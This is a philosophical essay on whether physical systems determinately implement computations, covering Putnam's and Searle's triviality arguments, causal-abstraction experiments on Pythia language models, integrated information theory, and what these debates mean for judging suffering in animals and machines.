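The proof translates each layer's values into new coordinates so that each coordinate records everything about the layer. There are always enough real numbers to do this, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many inputs. Any coordinate can then stand for any step of the algorithm. An intervention replaces one coordinate with the value it would have had on a different input, which creates a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. The translation can map each new combination to an unused set of layer values that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The translation is in effect a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as "a form of extreme overfitting".

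Unlike Chalmers's system of regions that record one another's contents, the network doesn't have to grow, because each coordinate has unlimited precision. But noise in a brain or rounding in a real computer would destroy such fine differences. So the theorem alone is a weak reason to think that a brain implements every algorithm that fits its behaviour.

The experiments are harder to dismiss, since they used ordinary computers. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of translation. The simplest left the units as they were, the second allowed rotations and reflections, which are linear, and the third used a reversible neural network that could learn complicated non-linear translations. For each, they replaced part of a hidden layer with its value from another input and measured how often the network then gave the output that the algorithm predicted. This proportion is called interchange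 intervention accuracy.

For hierarchical equality, they used a small three-layer network that solved the task with over 99 per cent accuracy, and tested three algorithms. The first compares both pairs and then compares the results, as the XNOR circuit does. The second computes only the first comparison as a separate step. The third stores the first object and then produces the answer.

The second task was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. The algorithm checks whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair and outputs the other one. The language models used for this task were from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

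| Network | Could it do the task? | Accuracy with non-linear translations |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect in every layer for the two algorithms that make comparisons; about 50% for the one that stores the first object |
| Hierarchical equality, untrained | No | Over 80% for the algorithm that compares both pairs |
| Pythia with 410 million parameters, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect |
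| Pythia with 31 or 70 million parameters, trained | No | Lower than before training |
| Pythia of every size, untrained | No | 100% |

An untrained language model has random parameters and can't finish the sentence, yet by this measure it perfectly implements an algorithm for finishing it. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the model fails the fifth condition. The learned translation must have supplied what the model lacked. When the researchers replaced part of a layer, the translation could turn the result into whatever values would make the rest of the model output the right name. The device attached to the bucket of water did much the same when it was given the right response to every ripple.

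Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found the translations strikingly hard to identify and could not learn them even with reversible networks. This is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object, for which accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small for that algorithm, since the hidden layers do seem to contain information about the first object.

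Permitting only linear translations gives more believable results. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with linear translations rose at about the time the model learned the task, whereas the most complex translations scored almost perfectly throughout training. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the intuition that this pattern favours linear translations. They add that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these may contribute some of the ability credited to the model.

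A linear rule would also exclude systems that seem to compute. Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, learn to repeat a series of symbols by using the size of a signal to encode each symbol's position. No linear translation separates the positions, but the networks repeat the series correctly. Some neuroscientists find linear mappings too permissive when applied to brains, and others find them too restrictive. If pain depended on an algorithm that an octopus stored non-linearly, a linear rule would be chauvinistic, because the geometry of the octopus's internal states would be enough to rule out its pain.

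### Facts about systems and rules for explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They are inclined to say that a system implements a computation if any translation at all makes the two match, because we can use the match to work out how to control the system, at least in principle. But they hold that such a claim can be true without explaining anything. A good explanation should help us predict what a system will do in new situations, and most of the translations the theorem provides won't.

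If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by using the XNOR circuit, she should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up or down, once she can tell them apart. If she fails, we should conclude that she was doing something narrower. A similar test counts against the complicated translations. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low.

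This is good advice for someone studying a network, but it doesn't rule out the translation in the theorem. That translation already covers every possible input, including every name and every arrow, so it can't fail on a new case. The test with new names catches only translations learned from a limited sample. To reject the one in the theorem, we have to prefer the kind of translation that could be learned from a limited sample. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right preference to vary with the task and the kind of system, and say that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them.

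So their reply gives a rule for good explanation, but they don't claim that it gives a further fact about which computations a system performs. In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, a commentary on Anderson and Piccinini's book, Curtis-Trudel similarly argues that we can have principled reasons to prefer one computational description of a system even when others are also true of it.

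For psychology, this may be enough. Pain is different, because whether an animal is suffering can't depend on what we want to predict. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more we could demand than a match under some translation. An algorithm sufficient for pain and one that merely produces the same behaviour would then explain an animal's cries equally well. But narrowing our interests wouldn't make it indeterminate whether the animal was suffering.

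A functionalist could try to base the rule on a fact about the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a computation is more likely to predict new behaviour if the states that carry it are "native to how the system works". In their small network, the second row gives the same weight to the two units we grouped as B₁, so it responds only to their sum, and it treats the two units we grouped as B₂ in the same way. The second row therefore groups these units as we did. In the second circuit, we had to combine D₁ and D₂ to find B₂, but no part of the circuit combines them. D₁ affects nothing, because C copies only D₂.

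This difference between the two systems exists regardless of what we want to explain, and it doesn't depend on their materials. It also suggests why linear translations work as well as they do, since a unit in the next layer can respond directly to a weighted sum of the units before it. But a later part can also recover information in several steps, as the recurrent networks must do when they repeat a series. A rule based on what later parts respond to would have to specify how many steps to allow, because with enough steps and machinery, a later part could do what the device did for the bucket.

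## Whether computation depends on an observer

The rules above are meant to reduce the number of mappings that count. But even if only two mappings were left, someone might still have to choose between them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* gives the example of an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. The inputs and the output are each at either 0 or 5 volts, and the output is at 5 volts only if both inputs are.

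| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading 5 V as 1 and 0 V as 0 | Reading 5 V as 0 and 0 V as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

On the first reading, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. On the second, it computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Each label covers one natural range of voltages, and under either reading the gate would respond correctly even to inputs it never receives. The gate therefore passes the tests that Putnam's rock failed, but nothing in it makes AND a better description than OR.

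Putnam's theorem implies that every object performs far too many computations. A different objection is that what an object computes is not settled until somebody interprets it.

### Searle's wall

In his Chinese room argument of 1980, John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without understanding any of them. He concluded that following formal rules is not enough for understanding. In 1990 he went further and argued that physical objects don't follow formal rules in their own right, because the same physical states can be interpreted in incompatible ways. His example was the wall behind him. So many molecules are moving in it that some pattern of their movements has the structure of WordStar, a 1980s word processor, and we could therefore interpret the wall as running WordStar.

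Schweizer notes that the philosopher Jack Copeland supplied the missing proof in 1996. Copeland treats the specification of a computer and its program as a set of sentences, such as "if the register contains 1, the machine halts". A labelling scheme matches the terms in these sentences to parts of an object. Copeland's result, which he called "Searle's Theorem", is that for any such specification and any object with enough distinguishable parts, some labelling scheme makes every sentence true of the object.

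The theorem is a variant of an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had held that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection of things can be given any structure its size allows, so on Russell's view we would know only how many things there are. Copeland did not accept Searle's conclusion. He required that the labelling scheme not be devised after the fact to fit what the object did, and that it also be right about what the object would have done in other circumstances.

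To conclude from Searle's Theorem that computation depends on an observer, Searle needs a further premise, that an object computes only when someone has adopted one of the labelling schemes. The theorem itself doesn't mention observers. A labelling scheme is a mathematical function, which exists whether or not anyone has thought of it, so if every scheme counted, the wall would run WordStar even in a universe with no observers.

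If computation requires an interpreter, the rock has no mind rather than every mind, because nobody has interpreted it. But computational functionalism still has a problem, because a brain would also need an interpreter before it could compute anything. If the interpreter's mind also came from computation, the interpreter's brain would need an interpreter too, and so on without end.

### The mapmaker

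Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues in detail for this further premise. He begins with the simple mapping account, on which a function f maps a physical state p to an abstract state A, and asks where f and A are. On his view, abstract states are concepts. An animal forms the concept of red by extracting what its many experiences of red have in common, so the concept exists only in a creature that has had such experiences. He holds that f is an association in that creature's mind, so only p is in the machine. He calls the creature a mapmaker because he thinks "observer" sounds too passive.

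Lerchner accepts that physics can produce stable, separate states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts. He calls this discretization. He thinks only a mapmaker can assign those states to a finite set of symbols chosen in advance, which he calls alphabetization. On his view, physics fixes how an analogue clock's hands move, but only a mapmaker can make a certain pair of angles mean three o'clock.

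To show that a mechanism doesn't determine what is being computed, he imagines a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Under one key for interpreting them, the voltages represent Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Under other keys, they represent the same music played backwards or a stream of stock market prices. The voltages themselves give no reason to prefer one key over another. He concludes that functionalists have the order wrong. In his view, consciousness comes first, then concepts, then computation, so computation can't produce consciousness.

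The example supports a weaker claim than this. It concerns a single sequence of voltages, and a functionalist already has reason to deny that one run determines which computation a machine performs. A machine that played Beethoven and a machine that tracked share prices could go through the same sequence, but they would react differently if we changed a voltage halfway through.

Lerchner's strongest point concerns grouping. When a voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the circuit changes physically but the computation does not, and he says this is because a mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages as the same. In a working circuit, however, the next transistor also responds to both in the same way. Engineers designed it to do so, but it would keep doing so if they all died, and only the name "1" depends on them.

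He also has to explain how the first mapmaker arose. He says that an organism's metabolism filters its surroundings into discrete states, without the organism choosing how to divide them. If so, some physical processes group states without an interpreter, and he needs to explain why a transistor can't. He could answer, perhaps correctly, that the transistor's states have no meaning, but a functionalist who defines pain by its causes and effects never claimed that "1" meant anything to the transistor.

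Lerchner adds that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. The same is true of a neuron, which fires when its membrane voltage crosses a threshold. Functionalists think pain is a matter of the way many such events are organised, so they don't expect to find it as an extra cause inside any single event.

### Interpreting and implementing

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) reply to Lerchner by distinguishing interpretation from implementation. People interpret a system when they attach labels to its states, such as calling a voltage "1" or a pattern of activity "cat". Implementation is something the system does. Once we know which voltage ranges matter, it is a fact about the circuit whether a voltage opens a gate and changes what happens later.

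They propose two criteria that a computational property must meet to be a candidate for making a system conscious, though neither is meant to be sufficient. The first is that the property must survive any relabelling that leaves the system's dynamics unchanged, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the x-axis and the y-axis. Being an AND gate fails this test, because swapping 0 and 1 turns AND into OR. But the gate also has a property that holds under either labelling: one of its two output levels occurs only when both inputs are at that level.

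The choice between AND and OR was never much of a problem for functionalism, because definitions like Block's use variables instead of names for mental states. Swapping two names throughout a pattern of causes and effects doesn't change the pattern.

Ma and Kanai's second criterion requires the property to depend on variables that constrain one another, and interventions must reveal how they do so. A strip made of two metals, which bends as it warms, meets the first criterion because its bending doesn't depend on how anyone labels it. It also responds reliably when we heat it. But on a simple description it has only one variable, so it lacks the internal organisation that the second criterion requires. A recording fails because, if we change an intermediate state, the playback doesn't respond as the original system would have.

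They then divide the work of describing a system into three choices, which they think critics run together.

| Choice | Example | What could show that we chose badly |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reading voltages as music or as share prices | Nothing, since every label gives the same predictions |
| Partition: the system's boundary, its variables and the permitted interventions | Describing neurons by firing rate or by membrane potential | Interventions that lack the effects the description predicts |
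| Grain: how finely to distinguish states | Treating each neuron as a unit, or each group of neurons | The system's own dynamics, once we have fixed a partition and a criterion |

Ma and Kanai argue that only the labels are arbitrary. They expect Lerchner to object that choosing a set of interventions is already choosing an alphabet. They answer that a partition, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system, because the effects it predicts may never appear.

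This is a good answer to the claim that everything is labelling, but Ma and Kanai admit it is conditional. They offer no principle by which a system determines its own partition. They say that predictions and experiments constrain the choice, so two partitions could still both predict well but imply different computations.

Of the systems Ma and Kanai consider, a Hopfield network most clearly meets their criteria. It is a set of units whose connections store patterns. Suppose a network has five units, each either on or off, and stores one pattern and its opposite, in which every unit is switched. If we switch one or two units, the others switch them back, but if we switch three, the network settles into the opposite pattern. Renaming the units changes none of this, and the units constrain one another, so the network meets both criteria. Ma and Kanai still don't think it is conscious, because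 it lacks other features that theories of consciousness require, such as a model of itself.

A lookup table that gives the same outputs fails because changing its internal states reveals no tendency to correct errors or settle into patterns. A standard transformer chatbot also fails, at least across sessions, because its internal activity is temporary and most of what persists is in the stored text of the conversation, which Ma and Kanai count as external. But this result depends partly on where we draw the system's boundary. The chatbot reads the stored text back in to produce each new word, so a system that included both the model and the text would have a lasting state that its own activity alters.

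The case of the lookup table caused Ma and Kanai some difficulty in their own work. In an earlier paper, they had grouped a system's states by their future behaviour. Let bₓ(w) be the output a system gives if it starts in state x and receives the series of inputs w. Two states x and y count as the same if

bₓ(w) = b_y(w) for every possible w.

Nobody has to choose this grouping once the inputs and outputs are fixed. In the machine that sells Coke for 15 cents, it puts the state after one 10-cent coin together with the state after two 5-cent coins, because both lead to the same outputs whatever coins follow. But it also gives a complete lookup table the same structure as any system that behaves in the same way, as Kanai and Ma (2026) acknowledge in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, so their way of removing the observer leads back to behaviourism.

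Their solution is to include interventions on, and measurements of, a system's internal parts. Two systems then share a structure only if their internal responses match as well as their outward behavior. The solution also requires the divisions between computational states to make a causal difference in the system. This excludes the lookup table, but a theory of consciousness has to include a rule for which interventions and measurements are allowed.

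### Letting the system choose the grain

Shagrir gives a harder case than the two-voltage gate, because it leaves open how to group the voltages, not just which group to call 0 and which to call 1. His gate has three voltage ranges: low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5). It gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output otherwise. If we group low with middle as 0, the gate computes AND. If we group middle with high as 1, it computes OR. Both groupings satisfy the strong conditionals, and swapping the names 0 and 1 doesn't turn one grouping into the other.

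One way to choose a description is by its effective information, a measure that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has used to compare coarse and fine descriptions. We set a system to each of its possible states equally often and measure, in bits, how much information its next state gives about the state we put it in. For Shagrir's gate, we can do the same with inputs and outputs. The effective information is 0.99 bits if we keep all three ranges separate and 0.81 bits if we group them into two in either way. By this measure, the best description of the gate has three levels, so it is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate.

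The most detailed description of a system doesn't always have the highest effective information. Suppose a system has eight states. Seven of them lead at random to one of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. Described this way, the system has only 0.54 bits of effective information, because we can usually infer little about the previous state from the next one. If we group the seven together, the system has two states, each of which always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to one bit.

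Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, applies a similar idea to consciousness. It starts from the assumption that every experience has certain features, such as being unified and definite, and looks for physical properties to match them. To find what is conscious in a brain, we would take a set of units in their current state and work out, by considering interventions, how far the set constrains its own past and future. We would then find the way of dividing the set that loses the least of this constraint. The amount lost is the set's integrated information. We would repeat this for other sets, including overlapping ones, and for coarser and finer units and longer and shorter time steps. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, only the set, unit size and time step with the most integrated information count. So if groups of neurons score higher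 than the single neurons within them, the groups are the right units, regardless of which units a neuroscientist prefers.

This avoids the need for an interpreter, but it also gives up much of what made functionalism attractive. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reproduces an example from the IIT literature that compares three systems, each made of three binary units. Each system gives an output after eight inputs of 1, and all three go through their overall states in the same way. But their units are connected differently, so under IIT one has a high value, another has a lower value, and the third counts as two separate things. A system with no feedback has a value of zero, even if its outputs match those of a system with feedback. A computer that simulates a brain also has a low value under IIT at every level of description, because a few components, such as a serial processor,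 carry out all the steps.

A person could accept that physical dynamics determine the right grain without accepting IIT. Ma and Kanai do so, and they acknowledge that different measures can select different grains in the same system. They think the choice between measures depends on what one takes consciousness to be, and that evidence from brains can help decide it. The choice is therefore between theories of consciousness, and if one of those theories is true, whether a system is conscious doesn't depend on which one we choose.

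*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* sorts fourteen objections to the possibility of consciousness in digital computers into three degrees of force. It places triviality in the lowest and IIT in the highest. Triviality threatens the claim that computation makes a system conscious. If that claim is false, something else makes a system conscious, and a digital computer might have it. Lerchner's argument has the same limit. He concludes that digital architectures can't become moral patients, but he also allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution. His argument therefore shows at most that running a program wouldn't make a system conscious.

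Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, arrange theories of consciousness by the level of description critical to each. They put computation and intrinsic causal structure on separate levels, so someone who thinks that computation depends on an observer can move credence from one to the other, which can have a large effect on the result. In their illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and spreads credence over the levels. They warn that this range shows sensitivity to assumptions and isn't an estimate.

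### Accepting that computation is everywhere

Schweizer agrees with Searle that computation is not intrinsic to physical systems, but he denies that this is a problem. Searle and his opponents both assume that having a mind is an intrinsic, all-or-nothing property. Schweizer thinks having a mind is a matter of degree across many capacities, with no sharp line anywhere between amoebas and apes. Other sciences manage without a sufficient condition for belonging to their categories, such as tectonic plates or even brains.

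He asks us to suppose that cognitive scientists discover that the human brain runs a language of thought, a system of internal sentences that encode beliefs and desires. The discovery would let them predict what a person will say and which brain state will come next. A pail of water can be mapped onto the same language of thought, but a scientist who hears this can reply, "Yes, and so what?", because the pail does nothing that needs a psychological explanation.

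The reply works because Schweizer has given up the claim that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. For him, a computational description is a tool for predicting certain systems, just as we may describe a clock as a timekeeper, a thermometer or a doorstop. Psychologists can therefore keep using computational descriptions, but functionalists are left without an account of why the person has a mind and the pail doesn't. Schweizer would point to the person's capacities, such as using language and planning. Those are facts about behaviour and its causes, so a functionalist could accept most of his answer by including them in the definition of the organisation that a mind requires.

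Curtis-Trudel also accepts that every system implements every computation, but he treats implementation as a relation between a system, a computation and a labelling scheme, which includes how the system's physical states are grouped. He compares this with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks for its number, you can't answer until you know whether to count cards or packs. The answer is 52 if you count cards and 1 if you count packs, but that doesn't make counting trivial.

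On this view, Putnam's rock needs a new scheme for each automaton. Once we fix a scheme, whether a system implements a given computation is an empirical question, and the answer may be no. Engineers have good reasons to group a circuit's voltages into the ranges it was built to keep apart, as neuroscientists do to group brain states by features such as firing rates. Under a scheme of that kind, a rock very probably computes nothing.

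Frege's example also shows that facts can be relative to a scheme without depending on an observer. The pile contains 52 cards whether or not anyone counts them. A person chooses what to count, but the number depends on the pile. Likewise, the gate computes AND relative to one scheme and OR relative to the other, whether or not anyone is observing it.

Pain is harder to fit into this pattern. "How many?" is incomplete until someone adds "cards" or "packs", but "Is it in pain?" doesn't seem incomplete. A functionalist who adopts Curtis-Trudel's account still has to say which schemes are relevant to pain, and Curtis-Trudel takes no position on whether any scheme is privileged by nature. He also accepts that the best schemes for brains might not apply to digital computers, or the reverse, and that scientists may have to make do with standards that vary by context. This is awkward for anyone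 who wanted functionalism to explain what a human's pain and a silicon Martian's have in common.

### Fixing the computation by its content

Shagrir draws a different conclusion from his gate with three voltage ranges. Its physical organisation supports both AND and OR, so he thinks what its states represent helps determine which one it computes. Suppose the gate is part of an animal's nervous system. If only high voltages represent danger, the gate computes whether both inputs signal danger. If middle voltages represent danger too, it computes whether at least one input does. Accounts of this kind are called semantic because they distinguish computations partly by content.

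Sprevak has argued for a semantic account of computation by asking what makes two machines compute the same thing. One adding machine might take Roman numerals and another Arabic numerals. Their inputs have different shapes, and neither machine could process the other's. On his account, they compute the same thing because their inputs and outputs stand for the same numbers.

If content came from an interpreter, a semantic account of computation would be circular as part of a theory of mind, because the mind would depend on computation, computation on content, and content on the interpreter's mind. The same regress threatened Searle's version. It is a worse problem for functionalists than Putnam's theorem, because reducing the number of mappings would not stop it.

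Semantic accounts can avoid the circle if content has a source that isn't mental. Many philosophers think a brain state can represent danger because danger regularly causes it, or because it evolved to signal danger. Ma and Kanai count causal relations with the environment as part of a system's real structure, and exclude only content that an interpreter stipulates.

Even so, if content depends on the environment, a semantic account of computation has odd implications for experience. Imagine two brains with the same activity and internal connections, one in a body and the other wired to a machine that sends it the same signals. Their states might represent different things, so on a semantic account they might perform different computations. It is easy to accept that this difference could affect what the brains are thinking about, but much harder to accept that it could give only one of them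 a toothache.

Content could instead come from inside the system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a state represents something only if a downstream user relies on it for some purpose. If the user can be another part of the same brain, no outside interpreter is needed, and the two brains could share whatever content matters for the toothache. But this account has the same problem as Geiger, Harding and Icard's appeal to native states, because a sufficiently elaborate user could extract any content it needed from a bucket of water.

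## What moral concern requires of an answer

Someone who has to decide how to treat octopuses or hens can't wait for philosophers to agree on what implementation is, and she might not need to. She could learn enough to act from a theory that leaves much of the metaphysics open, and even a metaphysically complete theory might not help her. How much she needs to know depends partly on whether "Is it suffering?" has an objective answer, and people who take the question seriously disagree about whether it does.

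### Tables and suffering

Tomasik, writing on Reducing Suffering, compares being conscious with being a table. Any large enough block of stone contains the shape of a table, since we can imagine carving away the rest. Nobody concludes from this that the block is a table, or that being a table has nothing to do with structure. Some things are more naturally interpreted as tables than others, and those are the things we call tables. Similarly, a mapping on which a rock is in pain exists, but it gives us no reason to say that the rock has a mind.

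Tomasik thinks philosophers resist the comparison because they assume consciousness is something added to the physics, which a thing either has or lacks. In his view, "conscious" is only a name for certain physical processes, which are much more complicated than tables.

The comparison works only if the rock's mapping is defective, as the imagined table is. We can't put a plate on the imagined table, because the rest of the stone is in the way. Tomasik finds a similar defect in unnatural mappings. If we have a good model of a dog's brain and see that the dog's thirst signals are active, we can predict that it will go to its water bowl. But mapping the same signals onto the molecules of a wall doesn't help us predict where any molecule will go next.

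Johnson (2017) argues in *Against Functionalism* that nobody can build an ethics on a concept like this. He was criticising the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that worked on reducing suffering and included Tomasik among its researchers. In his view, we can care about something only to the degree that we can define it objectively. He invents the word "gnireffus", which is "suffering" backwards. If someone told us that preventing gnireffus is a moral imperative, but that no definition of it is privileged and that we can't objectively tell whether a physical system has it, we would have no idea what to do.

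Johnson's other example is a bag of popcorn. Shaking it simulates someone's torture under at least one mapping, but not under others. He says that a computationalist has no clear answer to whether you tortured anyone. He adds that if no mapping is the correct one, it is impossible to work out which computations matter most.

Max Daniel, who directed the institute at the time, replied that nobody minds this sort of vagueness in the word "table". Johnson answered that a word that gets its meaning from its place in our language loses that meaning as we move away from the contexts where we usually use it, and that the institute wanted to talk about suffering in simulated brains and video game characters. This is the best part of his case. Two campers can leave unsettled whether the flat rock they eat on is a table, but if they disagree about whether a simulated brain is in agony, they also disagree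 about whether to switch it off.

The problem also arises with familiar cases such as animals. Tomasik believes that a great many animals suffer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also holds a computational view, was confident that animals lack higher-order reasoning and so aren't conscious. Johnson thinks that if there is no fact about which of them is right, they can only set one intuition against another.

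Tomasik has a good reply to the invented word, which is that nobody has ever had an example of gnireffus. We learned the word "suffering" from burns, toothaches and grief, and any account of it has to fit those cases. He told Johnson that a good definition of consciousness should also fit our feelings of empathy, our principles against discrimination and what we know about cognition. These constraints can persuade people even if there is no further fact. Someone who excludes animals because they lack higher-order reasoning has to account for human babies, who seem to lack it too.

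Johnson objects that opinions won't converge unless there is a common truth for them to converge on. But people might also converge because they have similar sympathies and learn the same facts about brains. That sort of agreement, however, does little for a creature most people find hard to sympathise with.

The popcorn example shows that there are many mappings, but Johnson's argument also requires that no mapping be better than another. Jessica Taylor wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she could accept that our judgements about which physical systems implement which computations are complex, like human values, and that no simple rule captures them. She didn't think this would be inconsistent, but she thought it made sense to look for a cleaner rule.

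### What a realist still needs

Johnson's own proposal is qualia formalism, the idea that a mathematical object could represent each experience precisely. He is a realist in Torrance's (2014) sense, meaning he holds that moral status and the capacity for experience are both objective properties. A realist can say that everyone might be wrong about hens. Tomasik can say that we might change our minds about them if we knew more and thought harder, but he can't say that our considered view would still be mistaken.

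However, realism implies only that there is an answer. Even if we knew every mathematical object that could represent an experience, we would still need a rule for finding the one that represents a given animal's experience, and for deciding where one system stops and another starts.

Johnson hopes to avoid the trouble with mappings by staying closer to physics. Tomasik argues that the trouble affects almost any description above the level of basic physics, including the theory that pain is the firing of C-fibres. If a C-fibre is anything with the right structure, we can imagine picking out C-fibres in any lump of matter, choosing a slightly different set at each moment so that they seem to fire. If we add that C-fibres must contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, a contrived mapping can still find them in a piece of muscle by treating its atoms as if they were somewhere else. We can probably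 stop this by requiring the right elements in the right places, but the theory would then imply that an octopus whose nerves are built differently feels no pain.

So the realist, like the functionalist, has to find a way between chauvinism and liberalism. Both need a rule for determining which minds a physical system contains. They disagree about what would make the rule correct, but they can agree on much of what it has to do. To guide moral decisions, it has to distinguish between systems, allow our actions to make a difference, limit the number of minds and determine whether an experience is good or bad.

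### Distinguishing between systems

A rule that implies everything has the same minds gives us no reason to care more about a hen than about her cage. Under such a rule, a charity couldn't explain why it spends money on moving hens out of cages.

The rule doesn't have to draw a sharp line. We can help hens without knowing what to think about jellyfish, unless we are choosing between them, in which case we need at least a rough ordering.

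Encryption is a harder case. Johnson quotes a thought experiment that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to his former student Andy Drucker. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose a computer runs a simulation of your brain this way, and the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to turn one random string into another. Aaronson asks whether it is silently producing your consciousness.

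If the answer depended on whether anyone could recognise the computation, the computer would gain a mind when the key arrived, although nothing inside it had changed, so recognisability is a poor basis for moral concern. A rule based on strong conditionals seems to count the simulation as a mind wherever the key is, because decryption gives a mapping that would have worked for other inputs too. The mapping looks as obscure as the rock's, but one key works for the whole simulation, whereas Putnam had to add a new entry to his mapping for every minute of the rock's history.

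### Whether our actions matter

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec accepts every mathematically possible mapping. He reasons that a simulation remains the same if we change how the computer stores its data, and that the storage can be as indirect as we like. On his view, a big enough table could translate the passage of time into the history of any possible world, and with the right table, the jostling atoms in a rock are a self-aware mind. He concludes that all these worlds exist in the way that numbers exist for a Platonist, and that brains, computers and books only give us views of them.

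Moravec acknowledges that this has "scary moral implications". If he is right, mistreating a person is no worse in itself than choosing a cruel action in a video game, because the suffering already existed and we have only looked at it.

He replies that our choices still decide which world we go on to live in. Cruelty to someone in the street has consequences that spread and can't be reversed, while most of what happens in a game is undone if the player forgets it. But he accepts that if a detailed simulation of individuals writhing in pain, or even a physical enclosure containing them, is sealed off from the rest of the world, its creators are not necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters. He thinks what matters is the effect on those who watch and the risk that a tortured mind will get out.

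This ignores the victims and considers only the danger to ourselves. I doubt Moravec can defend even that. To say that a torturer will have to live in a worse world, Moravec has to pick out one future person as the torturer's continuation. But if every mapping counts equally, the torturer has continuations in all the worlds, including the pleasant ones, whatever he does.

Greg Egan responds to the same difficulty in *The Dust Theory*, a page of questions and answers about his 1994 novel *Permutation City*. Some of the novel's characters believe that a mind exists wherever its states do, even if they are scattered like dust through space and time. Readers asked why these characters should try to achieve anything if the same events will happen to versions of them regardless. Egan answers that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story.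 In a review of the novel, Cosma Shalizi complains that the characters' plan to launch a new universe makes no sense, since on their own theory that universe already exists, "whatever you do in this one".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a similar threat from cosmology. If the universe is infinite, as the evidence he cites suggests, chance will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Suppose that two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience, a view he calls Unification. We could then never cause any pain, because every pain would already exist somewhere. Bostrom treats this as a reason to reject Unification. He holds that duplicate brains have separate experiences, so burning someone adds a pain to the world even if an identical person is in pain in a distant galaxy.

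His solution doesn't help someone who counts all mappings equally. In Bostrom's infinite universe, there is one fewer pain if we don't burn the person. If all mappings count equally, there isn't even one fewer, because the unburned person's own body is in the same agony on some other mapping.

Tomasik makes the point with a bet. A computer in a blue room runs one copy of a person, and computers in a red room run two more. The copies can't see their rooms, so they all think the same thoughts and will make the same choice. If the person wants as many copies as possible to win money, they should all bet on red. But if the person also identifies with gerrymandered copies in the walls of buildings, "it doesn't much matter what it chooses", because those copies win on some mapping whatever happens. The software copies will carry out the decision, but the mapping used to find a copy in the wall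 will almost certainly fail at the next step, unless someone extends it afterwards to fit.

This is an argument against treating all mappings equally, and a functionalist can avoid it by rejecting some mappings or giving them less weight. Requiring strong conditionals isn't enough on its own for inputless automata, because a rock with a clock and a dial implements every such automaton whatever we do to the hens. The requirement works much better for automata with many interacting parts, because hurting an animal changes how its parts interact.

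We also have a non-ethical reason to reject equal treatment. Egan knows of no purely logical refutation of the dust theory, but he thinks the orderliness of our world is strong evidence against it. If every arrangement containing observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those with uniform physical laws by billions to one. We should then expect to find ourselves in chaos rather than in the orderly world we observe.

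Bostrom reasons similarly about measuring the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. Our reading of 2.7 kelvin is evidence for that temperature because, if it is right, far more observers will get 2.7 than 3.1. On Unification, there would be only one experience of each exact kind and no reason to expect more experiences of correct readings than of incorrect ones, so the reading would not be evidence of the temperature. Counting all mappings equally seems to have the same effect, because there would be minds observing every possible reading. That would undermine the evidence for the physics that Putnam used to show that the rock had those mappings.

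### Several minds in one system

Even if our actions matter under a rule for identifying minds, the rule could still imply that there are far too many of them. Shagrir uses his gate with three voltage ranges to show how one machine might have two minds. That gate computes AND if only high voltages count as 1, and OR if middle voltages count as 1 too. He adds a second gate, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. The second gate computes AND under both groupings.

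In the chain below, the two kinds of gate alternate. Each gate after the first takes the previous gate's output and one new input.

| Gate | Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND on both groupings | High, middle | Middle | 1 AND 0 gives 0 | 1 AND 1 gives 1 |
| AND or OR | Middle, low | Middle | 0 AND 0 gives 0 | 1 OR 0 gives 1 |
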